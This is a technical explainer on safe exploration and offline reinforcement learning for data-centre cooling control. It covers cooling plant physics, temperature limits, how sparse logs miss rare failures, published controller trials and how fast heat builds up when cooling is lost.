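# Safe exploration of rare operating conditions in data-centre control

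## How data centres are cooled and what a learned controller does

Nearly all the electricity that servers in a data centre draw turns into heat, which a cooling plant carries outdoors. Jadhav and Liu's *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) estimates that the plant uses 30–40% of a data centre's electricity. Over the past decade, some operators have tried to reduce this with learned controllers, which choose cooling settings using a model or policy fitted to data instead of hand-written rules. The data come mostly from ordinary days, so they include little about chiller failures or record-breaking weather. Experimenting on the running plant could fill this gap, but it can also overheat the servers. Safe exploration means learning about such conditions while keeping the plant within stated limits.

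### From the chip to the outdoor air

In an air-cooled hall, fans inside each server pull cool air in at the front of the rack and blow it out hot at the back. Operators arrange the racks so that fronts face a shared cold aisle and backs face a shared hot aisle, which keeps the two streams from mixing. The air warms by about 6 °C to more than 22 °C as it passes through a server, according to Van Geet and Sickinger's *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* (2024), written for the US Department of Energy. It then returns to an air handler, where a fan blows it across a coil carrying cold water. The adjustable settings are the supply air temperature and the air handler's fan speed, which many halls regulate through the air pressure under a raised floor.

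Air is poorly suited to cooling the densest AI hardware. According to Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), a server tray would need to be nearly twice as large to fit the air-cooling equipment for the same chips. Newer halls instead run liquid, often water mixed with glycol, through cold plates that sit directly on the chips. The warmed liquid flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger that passes the heat to the building's water without letting the two liquids mix. Operators can change the temperature and flow rate of the coolant that the CDU supplies. Some designs add a valve for each group of servers.

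Heat usually passes from the air handler or the CDU into a chilled-water loop, which carries it to a chiller. The chiller is a large refrigeration machine whose compressor moves heat out of the chilled water and into a second, warmer circuit, the condenser-water loop. The main settings are the temperature of the water leaving the chiller, the number of chillers running, and the pressure or flow that the pumps maintain. Van Geet and Sickinger recommend supplying chilled water at about 13 °C or warmer, because the compressor then does less work.

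The condenser water flows to a cooling tower, where fans draw outdoor air past it and some of it evaporates, which cools the rest. Evaporation alone cannot cool the water below the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. This temperature depends on both the heat and the humidity of the air. Operators set the temperature of the water leaving the tower, or the speeds of its fans and pumps. In mild weather the tower can provide some or all of the cooling that the chillers otherwise would. Other sites use dry coolers, which evaporate no water and so depend on the ordinary air temperature.

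The arithmetic that ties these settings together is short. For a water loop that absorbs heat *Q* at a mass flow *ṁ*,

*T*(return) = *T*(supply) + *Q* / (*ṁ* · *c*)

where *c* is the heat capacity of water, about 4.19 kJ per kilogram per degree. A load of 10 MW in a flow of 200 kg/s warms the water by about 12 °C. Halve the flow and the rise doubles to 24 °C. Pump power, however, goes roughly with the cube of the flow, so halving the flow also saves about seven-eighths of the pumping energy. The change that saves the most energy is the same change that brings the return water closer to its limit, and operators tend to stay well away from it. Jadhav and Liu modelled the plant at Frontier, a liquid-cooled supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that gives off 8 to 28 MW of heat. Its main pumps run at about 200 kg/s in winter and 350–400 kg/s in summer, whatever the computing load. On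 their calculation that is 2.9 times the minimum safe flow.

### Layers of control

Fast local control loops make the minute-to-minute adjustments, and most of them are proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controllers. A PID controller compares a sensor reading with a target value, called the setpoint, and adjusts a valve, fan or compressor according to the size of the error, how long it has lasted, and how fast it is changing. If the setpoint for water leaving a chiller is 13 °C and the sensor reads 14 °C, the controller speeds up the compressor.

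In a conventional plant, the building management system supplies the 13 °C. It follows the operator's rules, such as starting another chiller above a certain load or letting the chilled water run warmer when the load is low. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, treat these rules as a hand-written policy.

A learned controller takes over some of those setpoints and normally leaves the PID loops alone. In the plant that Chervonyi and colleagues describe, the software recommends a temperature for the water leaving the chiller and a PID loop determines the compressor speed. Readings from live facilities reach the software every five minutes to an hour. A five-minute interval allows 288 decisions a day, or about 105,000 a year, which is a small data set by machine-learning standards. The local loops handle whatever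 happens between decisions. The old rules usually stay in place as a fallback controller, which takes over when operators switch off the learned controller or it fails a safety check. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes this arrangement in Google's autonomous system.

### State, action, reward, policy and model

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning how to act from the consequences of past actions. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) gives a full cooling-tower example for a benchmark based on a simulation of Frontier's cooling.

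The state is what the controller can observe at a given moment: the power that each section of each tower draws, the temperature of the water each tower sends back, and the outdoor wet-bulb temperature. The action is to raise or lower the temperature setpoint for that returning water. The reward is a number that scores the result. Here it is the negative of the towers' total power draw, so less power means a higher score. A policy is any rule that turns a state into an action. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and action, with the weather and the heat from the servers as outside inputs.

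Suppose the towers draw 300 kW while returning water at 24 °C. If the policy raises the setpoint by one degree, the fans slow down, the draw falls to 260 kW and the reward improves from −300 to −260. The water going to the servers is also one degree warmer, but this reward doesn't include water or server temperature, so the servers need separate protection. Naug and colleagues assign server temperature to another controller, which sets coolant temperature, pump flow and valves and has its own reward that penalises heat in the server groups. Both controllers act on the same plant, so each changes the conditions under which the other operates.

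An action now affects temperatures later, so the aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. Reinforcement learning works towards this by adjusting the policy over many trials, either on the plant or in a simulator. Some trials have to include actions that do not look best at the time, because otherwise the data would not include their effects. Trying such actions is called exploration. Offline reinforcement learning uses stored data instead of new trials.

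Model-predictive control chooses actions by planning with a transition model. Every five minutes, the software might divide the next hour into twelve steps, simulate many sequences of setpoints, discard those that push a predicted temperature past its limit, and pick the cheapest of the rest. It applies only the first step. Five minutes later it reads the sensors and plans a full hour again, so that forecast errors do not accumulate uncorrected.

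A planner can apply limits directly as constraints on the predicted temperatures, whereas a policy trained by reinforcement learning has to learn them through the reward or rely on an added safety check. But planning depends on the accuracy of its model. Jadhav and Liu cite work on building climate control in which simple rules did better than model-predictive control once model uncertainty exceeded about 67%. A trained policy needs no planning at run time, but in a state unlike any in its training data it has to extrapolate, with no guarantee that its output will be sensible.

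Model-predictive control and reinforcement learning overlap in practice. Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, fitted a model to data from a Google data centre and used it to regulate temperature and airflow. Despite the paper's title, its abstract describes the work as an application of reinforcement learning. Meta (2022) built a simulator in which its engineers can test control policies of either kind. The choice between the two methods matters less in rare conditions, because a planner whose model is wrong about a failed chiller and a policy that was never trained on one can both respond badly to the failure.

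### Temperature and humidity limits

The usual reference for safe conditions comes from ASHRAE, the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers, whose technical committee 9.9 draws up thermal guidelines with information from equipment manufacturers. The figures apply to the air entering the servers. Van Geet and Sickinger reproduce the 2021 values, in which classes A1 to A4 denote equipment with increasing tolerance:

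| | Recommended (A1–A4) | Allowable A1 | Allowable A2 | Allowable A3 | Allowable A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature, °C | 18–27 | 15–32 | 10–35 | 5–40 | 5–45 |
| Relative humidity, % | 8–70 | 8–80 | 8–80 | 8–85 | 8–90 |

Where tests show too much corrosion, the humidity ceiling drops to 50%.

Manufacturers test that equipment works throughout the allowable range, but those tests do not show that it will last there. Data Center Dynamics' *The common misconceptions of using the ASHRAE Thermal Guidelines* explains that the recommended range is meant to keep equipment reliable and also leaves a buffer for short excursions when cooling fails. A learned controller that saves energy by running close to 27 °C uses up part of that buffer. Van Geet and Sickinger suggest a supply setpoint of about 25–26 °C to leave room for error.

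These limits are not legally binding, and operators may choose their own, subject to the warranties on their servers. ASHRAE (2025) cited a Facebook data centre at 29.4 °C and a Microsoft site in Dublin at 35 °C as examples. However, raising the intake air temperature from 25 to 33 °C can make a server's fans turn 30% faster, which more than doubles their power use. For liquid cooling, ASHRAE defines water classes named after their upper temperature limit, so W32 equipment takes supply water at up to 32 °C.

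### Five kinds of rare operating condition

A rare operating condition is a plant state that seldom or never appears in the records. Extreme weather is the simplest example. In the Frontier model, water leaves the cooling tower 4 °C above the wet-bulb temperature. When the wet-bulb temperature reaches 30 °C, the tower therefore supplies water at 34 °C, which is too warm for W32 equipment. Without a chiller, no setpoint can make the water cool enough.

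Equipment faults change the cooling system itself. Frontier's main water system has three active branches, each with its own pump, and a fourth in reserve. One branch carries about half the total flow. If its pump failed, the servers on that branch would heat up while those on the other two stayed normal, and the average temperature across the three branches would understate the danger. Jadhav and Liu therefore require each branch to meet the temperature limit separately.

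AI computing has made load jumps sharper because thousands of processors start a job together. They can go from idle to full power within seconds, according to Phaidra (2026), a company that sells learned controllers. A PID loop that responds only to warmer coolant reacts three to five minutes later. By then the processors may have slowed down to protect themselves.

A sensor or communication fault can give the controller wrong data about a plant that is working properly. Humidity sensors drift without recalibration, which Van Geet and Sickinger list among the causes of control problems. If the sensors of two neighbouring air handlers disagree, one may add moisture to the room while the other removes it. A learned controller supervising both would receive two plausible readings and no sign that either was false. A broken network link has a similar effect if the software keeps acting on the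 last values it received.

The remaining kind is a combination of events, such as a chiller failing on a record-hot afternoon just as a large training job starts. In mild weather the cooling towers could have made up for the lost chiller, and under a light load the remaining chillers might have been enough despite the heat. Neither reserve is available when all three events coincide, so knowing how the plant handles each one separately is not enough to predict how it will handle them together.

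### Where operators use learned control

When *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025) appeared, most data centres still ran a PID loop for each cooling unit, with conservative manual tuning. Use of AI for cooling has grown since, and a few operators have published accounts of their own. Meta wrote in August 2026 that it had extended reinforcement learning from a pilot to the air-cooled data centres in its fleet. In the pilot, supply fans used 20% less energy and the site used 4% less water. The controller trains in a physics-based simulator. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) dates the company's use of AI for supply airflow to 2021. The rollout does not cover liquid cooling, which most of Meta's newest AI halls use.

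CoreWeave's *Liquid Cooling for AI Data Centers* reports that AI agents help manage heat in its liquid-cooled halls. Phaidra, the supplier, announced in March 2026 that its controller had cut temperature overshoots during sudden load increases by 75–80% compared with well-tuned PID loops. The controller reads rack power and adjusts CDU setpoints before the coolant warms. Phaidra also said that CoreWeave was extending the controller across its liquid-cooled fleet. NTT Data and the air-conditioning manufacturer Daikin planned to start a trial of AI cooling optimisation in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*.

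These results are hard to compare because Meta's 20% refers to supply-fan energy and Phaidra's figure to the height of temperature spikes. Neither is a saving for a whole plant. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that published savings may be little help in predicting what an operator will see at its own site.

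## Why operating logs say little about rare states

An operating log stores a plant's sensor readings and control actions. A plant that records these every five minutes adds 525,600 records in five years. If it loses cooling once in that time, for 30 minutes, six of those records, or about 0.001% of the log, cover the loss.

All six records come from the same event, with one outdoor temperature, one server load and one set of operator responses, so they give little information about a failure on a cold night at half the load. Combinations of conditions are even rarer. If three conditions each hold 1% of the time, independently, any given pair would coincide in about 53 records over five years on average, and all three in about half a record. Some conditions tend to occur together, such as hot weather and heavily loaded chillers, but the counts are still small.

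Training also gives these few records almost no weight. Most methods adjust a model to minimise its average squared error over the whole log. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster for hotel air conditioning that predicts temperatures five minutes ahead, with a root-mean-square error of 0.664 °C for air-handling units. If a model with that accuracy missed by 5 °C on each of the six failure records, its overall error across five years would rise from 0.6640 to 0.6642 °C, too small a change for an engineer comparing two versions of the model to notice. Giving the six records extra weight would only make the model fit one afternoon more closely.

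Safeguards against bad data can further reduce the weight of rare states. The hotel forecaster keeps learning while in use, so Ali and colleagues cap how much its parameters can change in each five-minute cycle. This stops a faulty sensor from corrupting the model. But a real emergency produces equally large errors, so the cap would also slow learning from it.

Even normal operation produces few records relative to the size of the problem. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a project by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane that had around 10,000 examples a month for a chiller model with 62 inputs and 25 outputs. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists data scarcity as one of two main obstacles to using reinforcement learning in data centres.

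### What a good controller removes from the log

A longer log does not necessarily help, because the existing controller keeps the plant close to its targets. A simplified server room shows why this matters. Let the change in temperature over five minutes be

Δ*T* = 0.01 · *Q* − 0.1 · *u*

where *Q* is the heat from the servers in kilowatts and *u* is the opening of the cold-water valve in percent. At 500 kW the servers alone would warm the room by 5 °C, and a perfect controller opens the valve to 50% to cancel this. At 600 kW it opens the valve to 60%. The temperature never changes, and the valve opening is always one-tenth of the heat load.

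Two wrong models fit this log perfectly. One predicts no change in temperature, whatever the valve does. The other has both signs reversed, so the servers cool the room and the valve warms it. If the valve jams shut at 500 kW, the room warms by 5 °C in five minutes, but the first model predicts no change and the second predicts a fall of 5 °C. Another ten years of the same records would not reveal either error, because both models predict every one of those records correctly.

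Real controllers are imperfect, so their logs contain some variation, but often not much. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, examined about 20 months of records from a server room in a Chinese data centre. Fan speeds and valve openings fell within narrow ranges because the operators had seldom changed the temperature targets of the PID loops. Most of the other measurements clustered around a single value. Such data have poor coverage, meaning that they contain only a small part of the range of possible states and actions.

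The hotel project shows how such a log can produce a faulty model. Ali and colleagues first built a simulator that predicted the effect of a valve setting by finding the seven most similar moments in the log and using what had happened next. The old controller had opened valves when rooms were hot, so open valves coincided with hot rooms in the log. On some units the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the cooling effect, and on most units moving the valve had no effect on the predicted temperature. Its energy predictions were also in the wrong direction on 26 of 45 units, where simulated energy use fell as the valve opened, although the two rose together in the raw data. The team had to add a rule that fixed the direction of the effect.

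### Three hours of exploration against a week of logs

Lazic and colleagues had records from the existing PID controllers on a Google server floor with dozens of air handlers, but judged the range of conditions too narrow to support accurate predictions outside it. So they collected new data by varying the controls at random.

Each air handler had two controls, its fan speed and its water-valve opening. Every 30 seconds, the software changed each of them by a random walk:

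*u*(*t*+1) = max( *u*min, min( *u*max, *u*(*t*) + *v* ) ), with *v* drawn uniformly from −Δ to Δ

Here *u*(*t*) is the current setting and *v* is the random change. The limit Δ prevents abrupt movements that could wear out the hardware. The max and min keep the setting inside a safe range that the team chose from past operation. For example, if the range is 30–80%, a fan is at 78% and the random change is +4 points, the new setting is 80%. Because the changes are random, the valve sometimes opens while the heat load is falling and closes while it is rising, so the valve's effect can be distinguished from that of the heat.

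The team used the data to fit a linear transition model:

*x*(*t*) = Σ *A*ₖ *x*(*t*−*k*) + Σ *B*ₖ *u*(*t*−*k*) + *C* *d*(*t*−1), summed over *k* = 1 to 5

The vector *x* holds temperatures and air pressures, *u* holds the control settings, and *d* holds the server power and the temperature of the incoming water. The model has to learn the matrices *A*, *B* and *C*. To reduce the number of parameters, the team let each sensor depend only on nearby equipment and shared parameters between similar positions on the floor. This was important because three hours of exploration supplies only 360 time steps.

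The comparison used three versions of the model, each trained on different data. Each version controlled the floor for about a day using model-predictive control. The cost combines fan power and water use, and the table covers only times and air handlers with temperature and pressure close to target.

| Training data | Average cost | Share of data close to target |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours of random exploration | 110.2 | 85.8% |
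| One week of PID logs | 117.9 | 77.2% |
| Three hours without exploratory actions | 140.4 | 87.9% |

The controller built from the week of logs cost 7% more to run than the one built from the exploration run and missed its targets more often, even though the logs contained 56 times more data. The old PID loops had kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water, so a model fitted to the logs could learn that difference but little about what the fans and valves do.

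The most expensive controller was trained on three hours of data in which the software always chose the action that looked best under its current model. These settings covered a wider range than the logs did, but that was evidently not enough by itself. Each setting was still a response to the state of the room, so the data contained no test of the controls independent of that state.

The advantage of exploration over the logs is less certain than it appears in the table. Across all the data, including times far from target, the average costs were 115.9, 116.6 and 139.9, so exploration and logs were nearly equal. Lazic and colleagues caution against comparing these averages directly, because the controllers differed in how well they held their targets and the incoming water was somewhat warmer during the third test. When they compared only periods with similar water temperatures and server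 loads, the exploration model had the lowest cost in all four groups.

The team also compared the exploration model with the existing PID loops, with both holding the same kind of target. The model's average cost was 116.7, against 142.2 for the PID loops. The model had the lower cost except when the water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded, where the PID loops did better. The team estimated that its full approach could save about 9% of the cost of cooling the server floor.

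In the tests by Lazic and colleagues, the incoming water stayed at roughly 20–21 °C and the servers ran at roughly 65–85% of their maximum load, so the results don't cover emergencies. Moving fans and valves at random can separate cause from effect within the normal range, but it can't produce a heatwave or a failed chiller. Lazic and colleagues state in a footnote that a long-running system might need further exploration for rare outside conditions, which they did not consider.

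### Extrapolation error

A reinforcement-learning controller has to compare the long-run results of different actions, including ones that the log does not contain. Many methods do this with a value function, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy π afterwards. For each recorded step from a state *s* to a next state *s*′, with reward *r*, training moves the estimate towards

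*r* + γ · *Q*(*s*′, π(*s*′))

where γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The log supplies the two states, the action and the reward. It may not contain π(*s*′), the action that the new policy would take next. The method then uses its own guess about the value of that action as if it were data.

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) used the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values that a method assigns to state–action pairs it has not seen. One cause is missing data, and another is that training concentrates on situations that are common in the log, which may not be the ones the new policy will meet. Giving more weight to the relevant records does not help if the log contains none.

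The estimates can be too high or too low, but the policy chooses the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to select one that is too high. If ten untried settings all have a true value of −260 and their estimates have random errors of about 20 either way, the highest estimate will be about −229 on average. The update then passes this overestimate back to earlier states. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of one unit that recurs at every step can build up to 99 units.

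Cooling logs make the problem worse, because they show the cost of cooling much more clearly than the cost of overheating. The reward that Zhan and colleagues used subtracts a penalty for fan speed and, for each cold-aisle sensor, a penalty of

ln(1 + exp(*T* − *T*limit))

before weighting. With their limit of 25 °C, the temperature penalty is about 0.05 at 22 °C and 3.05 at 28 °C. In a log where the aisle always stays near 22 °C, the penalty is close to zero in every record, whereas fast fans visibly lower the reward. A method that extrapolates from such data has good evidence that slower fans save energy and hardly any that they can overheat the servers.

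Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a simulated one-legged robot and a standard algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). In one experiment, two learners trained on identical data, but only one had chosen the actions that produced the data. The other performed much worse in every trial. In a second experiment, a learner trained on a million steps of data from a skilled controller. It soon began to choose actions the skilled controller had not taken, and its value estimates diverged.

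A learner that can act will eventually try an overrated action, observe the result and lower its estimate. An offline learner cannot test its estimates this way, so they can drift far from the actual returns. In one training run, the first hotel controller's value estimates drifted down to −34,000, while the actual returns in a later experiment were around −30.

### Staying near the data or penalising uncertainty

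The review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes distribution shift as a key challenge in offline reinforcement learning, in which the learned policy encounters state–action pairs that the data barely represent. Most offline methods therefore restrict the policy in some way.

One approach is to keep the policy's actions close to those in the log. In the version by Fujimoto and colleagues, a generative model proposes actions that resemble the recorded ones for the current state. A second network can adjust each proposal slightly, and the controller picks the one with the highest estimated value. They proved that, for finite problems without randomness, a simple form of the method does at least as well as the policy that produced the data, starting from any state in the data. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a first chiller failure, because the log contains no such state.

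Another method, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions so that the policy is less likely to choose them. *Offline Reinforcement-Learning-Based Power Control for Application-Agnostic Energy Efficiency* (2026) applies it to the power use of computers instead of their cooling, and notes that the method cannot evaluate a state–action pair missing from its training data. Keeping a policy close to past operation also limits how much it can improve on that operation.

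Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, instead let the policy depart from recorded actions wherever a transition model still seems reliable. Ideally, a state–action pair would count as known only if the model's predictions were guaranteed to lie within a set distance of the truth. Nobody can check this directly without data, so the practical version trains four neural networks on the same log, with different starting weights and a different order of examples. It measures the largest disagreement between any two of their predictions:

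disc(*s*, *a*) = max over *i*, *j* of ‖ *f*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *f*ⱼ(*s*, *a*) ‖

If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the pair counts as unknown and the simulated system moves to an artificial state called HALT. It stays there permanently and receives a large penalty at every step. A policy trained in this simulation learns to avoid unknown regions. If a plant's log contains chilled-water setpoints of 13–15 °C, the method might permit 16 °C, where the networks still agree, but send the simulated system to HALT at 20 °C.

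On a standard set of 12 tasks with simulated walking robots, the method averaged 64 points on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. Conservative Q-learning averaged 55, and an ordinary algorithm without offline safeguards averaged 4. Kidambi and colleagues also bound how far the policy can fall short of the best one. The quality of the data made a large difference. The method scored 3,663 in raw reward with data from a partly trained four-legged robot, but 1,001 with the same amount of data from random movements.

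Luo and colleagues used disagreement more mildly in their chiller controller. Several networks predict the energy each possible action would use, and the controller adds a multiple of their spread to the average prediction. If one action is predicted to draw 250 kW with a spread of 5 kW, and another 240 kW with a spread of 20 kW, a multiple of 1 gives totals of 255 kW and 260 kW, so the controller picks the first action because its total is lower. The networks learned from the energy the plant actually used over a fixed period after each recorded action, rather than from value guesses fed back into training. The system also retrained every day and sometimes explored on the live plant, so it did not rely on old logs alone.

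These methods protect a controller from dangers it can choose to avoid, such as trying a 20 °C setpoint, but it cannot choose to avoid a chiller failure. Once the chiller has failed, every available action may count as unknown and lead to the same HALT penalty, in which case the penalty gives the controller no reason to prefer the action that best cools the servers. The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. In the simplified server room above, all four could fit the log by predicting that the temperature never changes, and they would still agree on this after the valve had jammed.

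### An offline controller in a production data centre

Zhan and colleagues have published the most detailed test of offline reinforcement learning in a working data centre. They used two server rooms that host a large video-sharing website. The rooms had average server loads of about 550 and 610 kW, and each had 10 or 11 air-cooling units. The logs held about 180,000 and 140,000 records at five-minute intervals, each with more than 100 measurements and settings. The team trained without a simulator because they judged that simulators differ too much from real plants.

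The transition model has knowledge of the plant built into it to make the most of a narrow log. It is a graph neural network in which each sensor and cooling unit is a node. Links connect neighbouring sensors to each other, and sensors to the units that affect them. The model therefore does not have to learn from the data that a fan influences nearby aisles more than distant ones.

The model also has to satisfy a condition based on time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of physics have the same form when time runs backwards. It first compresses the state and the action into shorter lists of numbers, *z*ₛ and *z*ₐ. One network, *f*, predicts how *z*ₛ will change over the next step. Another, *g*, starts from the later state and predicts the change needed to return to the earlier one. The two changes should cancel, so training penalises

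‖ *f*(*z*ₛ, *z*ₐ) + *g*(*z*ₛ + *f*(*z*ₛ, *z*ₐ), *z*ₐ) ‖²

If *f* predicts a change of +2 and *g* then predicts −2, the penalty is zero. If *g* predicts −1.5, it is 0.25. The penalty requires only that the model's forward and backward predictions agree, which rules out many models that would fit a small data set by accident. The server room itself need not be reversible in the ordinary sense, and it isn't, because heat does not flow from cold air back to hot air by itself.

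The policy then maximises a sum of three terms:

λ · *Q*(*s*, π(*s*)) − (π(*s*) − *a*)² − (time-symmetry penalty)

The first term rewards a high estimated value, and λ sets its weight. The second keeps the policy close to the recorded action *a*. The third discourages actions for which the forward and backward predictions disagree, even where the log has no similar record. This lets the policy move somewhat beyond the logged actions, but the model's consistency is weaker evidence than a measurement, because a consistent model can still be wrong about a broken plant.

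The team built a testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit to run comparisons that the data centre's operator would not have allowed. They ran each method for six hours at average server loads of 4.9, 7.4 and 8.0 kW, with a strict cold-aisle limit of 22 °C. The alternatives included PID control, the model-predictive controller of Lazic and colleagues, and several offline methods. Conservative Q-learning and a DDPG-based cooling controller saved energy but let the aisle exceed the limit. Optimistic value estimates would produce this result, but the test did not isolate the cause. The new method kept the aisle within the limit at every load and had the best energy efficiency overall. It saved less energy without the time-symmetry condition.

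The testbed log covered only 61 days, but the team had deliberately varied the loads and control settings. Zhan and colleagues say this broader coverage made the task easier for the existing offline methods. Those methods may therefore do worse with an ordinary plant's log than the comparison suggests.

In the production rooms, the operator first let the policy control four cooling units, then six, and finally all of them. The next table shows the cooling units' electricity use as a share of the servers' electricity use.

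| | PID control | Policy on 4 units | Policy on 6 units | Policy on all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 4.3–4.4% | 3.6–3.7% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Room B | 6.0% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 4.9% |

These are relative savings of 14–21%. The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours in total during 2024, and the team recorded no violations of temperature or operating limits. In two 14-day runs in Room B, one under the policy and one under PID control, the cold aisles nearest the controlled units stayed below 25 °C.

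The percentages apply to the air-cooling units in the rooms and exclude the chillers, towers and pumps. In Room A the units' average draw fell from about 24 kW to about 20 kW, compared with a server load of more than 550 kW. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly further, which could have shifted some energy use to the water system. The team checked for this and found that the pump speed and water temperature stayed steady when the policy took over. The seasons also differ, because the PID figures in the table come from two days in May and the results for all units come from the autumn. But the share also fell within a single two-day period in each room when the policy took over from PID.

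None of the reported trials included an equipment failure, a sensor fault or extreme weather. The closest event was a sharp swing in server load in Room B, where the load on one rack dropped and then rose again. A cooling unit under PID control kept its fan speed constant and barely moved its valve, while a unit under the learned policy adjusted promptly. This is useful evidence about load changes, but it covers only one rack in a room with working cooling equipment. The 2,000 hours amount to about 12 weeks, and a rare event is unlikely in so short a time.

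The controller's smoothing of commands could be a disadvantage in an emergency. The software averages the policy's latest output with the previous four, so if the policy suddenly raises a fan from 40% to 90%, the first command is only 50%, and the command does not reach 90% until 20 minutes later. That delay matters little on an ordinary day, but it would take up most of a 30-minute cooling loss. More generally, Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their temperature limits may not ensure safety under certain special conditions, because they are penalties in the reward rather than firm constraints.

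### Offline learning in 2026

The hotel project, published in November 2026, is among the newest attempts to train a cooling controller from logs. Ali and colleagues dropped their lookup simulator after finding that every fix that worked pulled the policy back towards the recorded data, where a simulator was unnecessary. The second version learns each night from the building's records, with a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between its valve setting and the existing policy's. In a 60-day replay without this penalty and two related changes, the new policy drifted 49–90 percentage points from the existing one.

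So far, both versions have operated only in shadow mode, in which the software records its recommendations while the old controls continue to run the building. The team says this can show whether a controller is fit to take over, but not whether it saves energy or keeps people comfortable. The paper reports no test with failed equipment.

The shadow trial of the first version revealed gaps in the data even under ordinary conditions. From September 2026, that version made recommendations for 104 units in one hotel. The fans of the small room units were off in 23% of the cycles, but the training log had shown them as always on because the exported data did not include fan status. The policy had never trained on that class of unit, and its recommendations for those units jumped between the extremes of the valve's range.

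## What a wrong action costs on live equipment

An operator could fill the gaps in a log by trying the missing settings on the running plant. This is dangerous because servers keep producing heat when their cooling stops. In a power cut, for example, batteries usually keep the servers running while the chillers stop. A bad setpoint removes only part of the cooling, so heat builds up more slowly.

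### How fast heat builds up

If no heat leaves a room, its temperature rises at the rate

d*T*/d*t* = *Q* / *C*

where *Q* is the heat load and *C* is the heat capacity, the energy that warms everything in the room by one degree. For a single material, *C* is the mass multiplied by the specific heat.

One kilogram of air needs about 1 kJ to warm by one degree, so in a hall with 1,200 kg of air (about 1,000 cubic metres), the air's heat capacity *C* is 1,200 kJ per degree. With a 500 kW load and no cooling, the air warms by 500 / 1,200 = 0.42 °C per second, or 25 °C a minute. Starting from 25 °C, it would reach 32 °C, the allowable maximum for class A1 equipment, in about 17 seconds.

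A 130 kW liquid-cooled rack with 100 kg of water in its loop has a heat capacity of 419 kJ per degree, counting only the water. If the loop stops rejecting heat, the water warms by 0.31 °C per second, or 19 °C a minute. Starting at 27 °C, it would reach 45 °C in just under a minute.

The rack calculation assumes that the pump still runs and only the heat exchanger has failed. If the pump stops too, most of the water sits in pipes away from the chips, and at first only the metal and the little water in the cold plates absorb the heat. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) works through a similar case for computers in space, using a formula that also applies on the ground. A 25 kg unit that gives off 5 kW warms by about 0.4 °C per second and uses up a 25-degree margin in about a minute.

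Real halls warm more slowly than the air-only figure because the servers, racks and walls also absorb heat. Schneider Electric's *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage* compares them to sponges because they soak up heat and release it once cooling returns. If the 500 kW hall holds 20 tonnes of equipment with an average specific heat of 0.5 kJ per kilogram per degree, the total heat capacity rises to 11,200 kJ per degree. The hall then warms by 2.7 °C a minute, and the air takes 2.6 minutes to go from 25 to 32 °C. This calculation assumes that all the metal warms as fast as the air. In practice the metal warms more slowly, so a hall that has lost all its cooling should at first warm at a rate between 2.7 °C a minute and the air-only figure.

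Many failures leave some cooling in place. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a fuller balance for a liquid-cooled rack:

d*T*/d*t* = (1/*C*) · [ *Q* − (*T* − *T*room)/*R* − γ · *ṁ* · (*T* − *T*in) ]

The second term in the brackets is the heat that leaks into the room through a thermal resistance *R*. The third is the heat that coolant carries away when it enters at temperature *T*in and flows at rate *ṁ*, with γ converting flow into heat removal. Both terms grow as the rack warms, so the temperature eventually levels off. If full flow holds a rack 13 °C above the coolant temperature, the rack settles about 26 °C above it at half flow, ignoring the leak into the room. In a simulation in Mission Critical's *Maintaining Cooling in a Hot Crisis*, temperatures at four points also levelled off after two of a room's four cooling units stopped.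 They settled at new values within two minutes, although one hot aisle had become much hotter.

Some ways of saving energy leave less time to respond when cooling fails. LabOnline's *Data centre temperature rise during a cooling system outage* (2013) lists warmer supply air, cooling equipment sized closely to the load, and panels that separate hot and cold aisles. It also lists denser racks as a factor. According to Wild's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (2026), liquid cooling tends to shorten the time further because it carries more heat with less material to absorb it. Wild's engineering firm, Cundall, modelled one design without battery-backed cooling or storage tanks, and found that temperatures passed ASHRAE's limits within seconds.

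Most recorded failures have unfolded more slowly. At Microsoft's West US 2 region in May 2026, servers began to shut themselves down 26 minutes after the mains power failed, according to Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026). At its Australia East region in August 2023, five chillers failed to restart after a voltage dip. Almost three hours later, staff decided to shut down two halls, according to the timeline in Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023). Those halls had two more chillers on standby, as iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus when Azure went* reported, so some cooling may have survived.

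### Protection that acts between decisions

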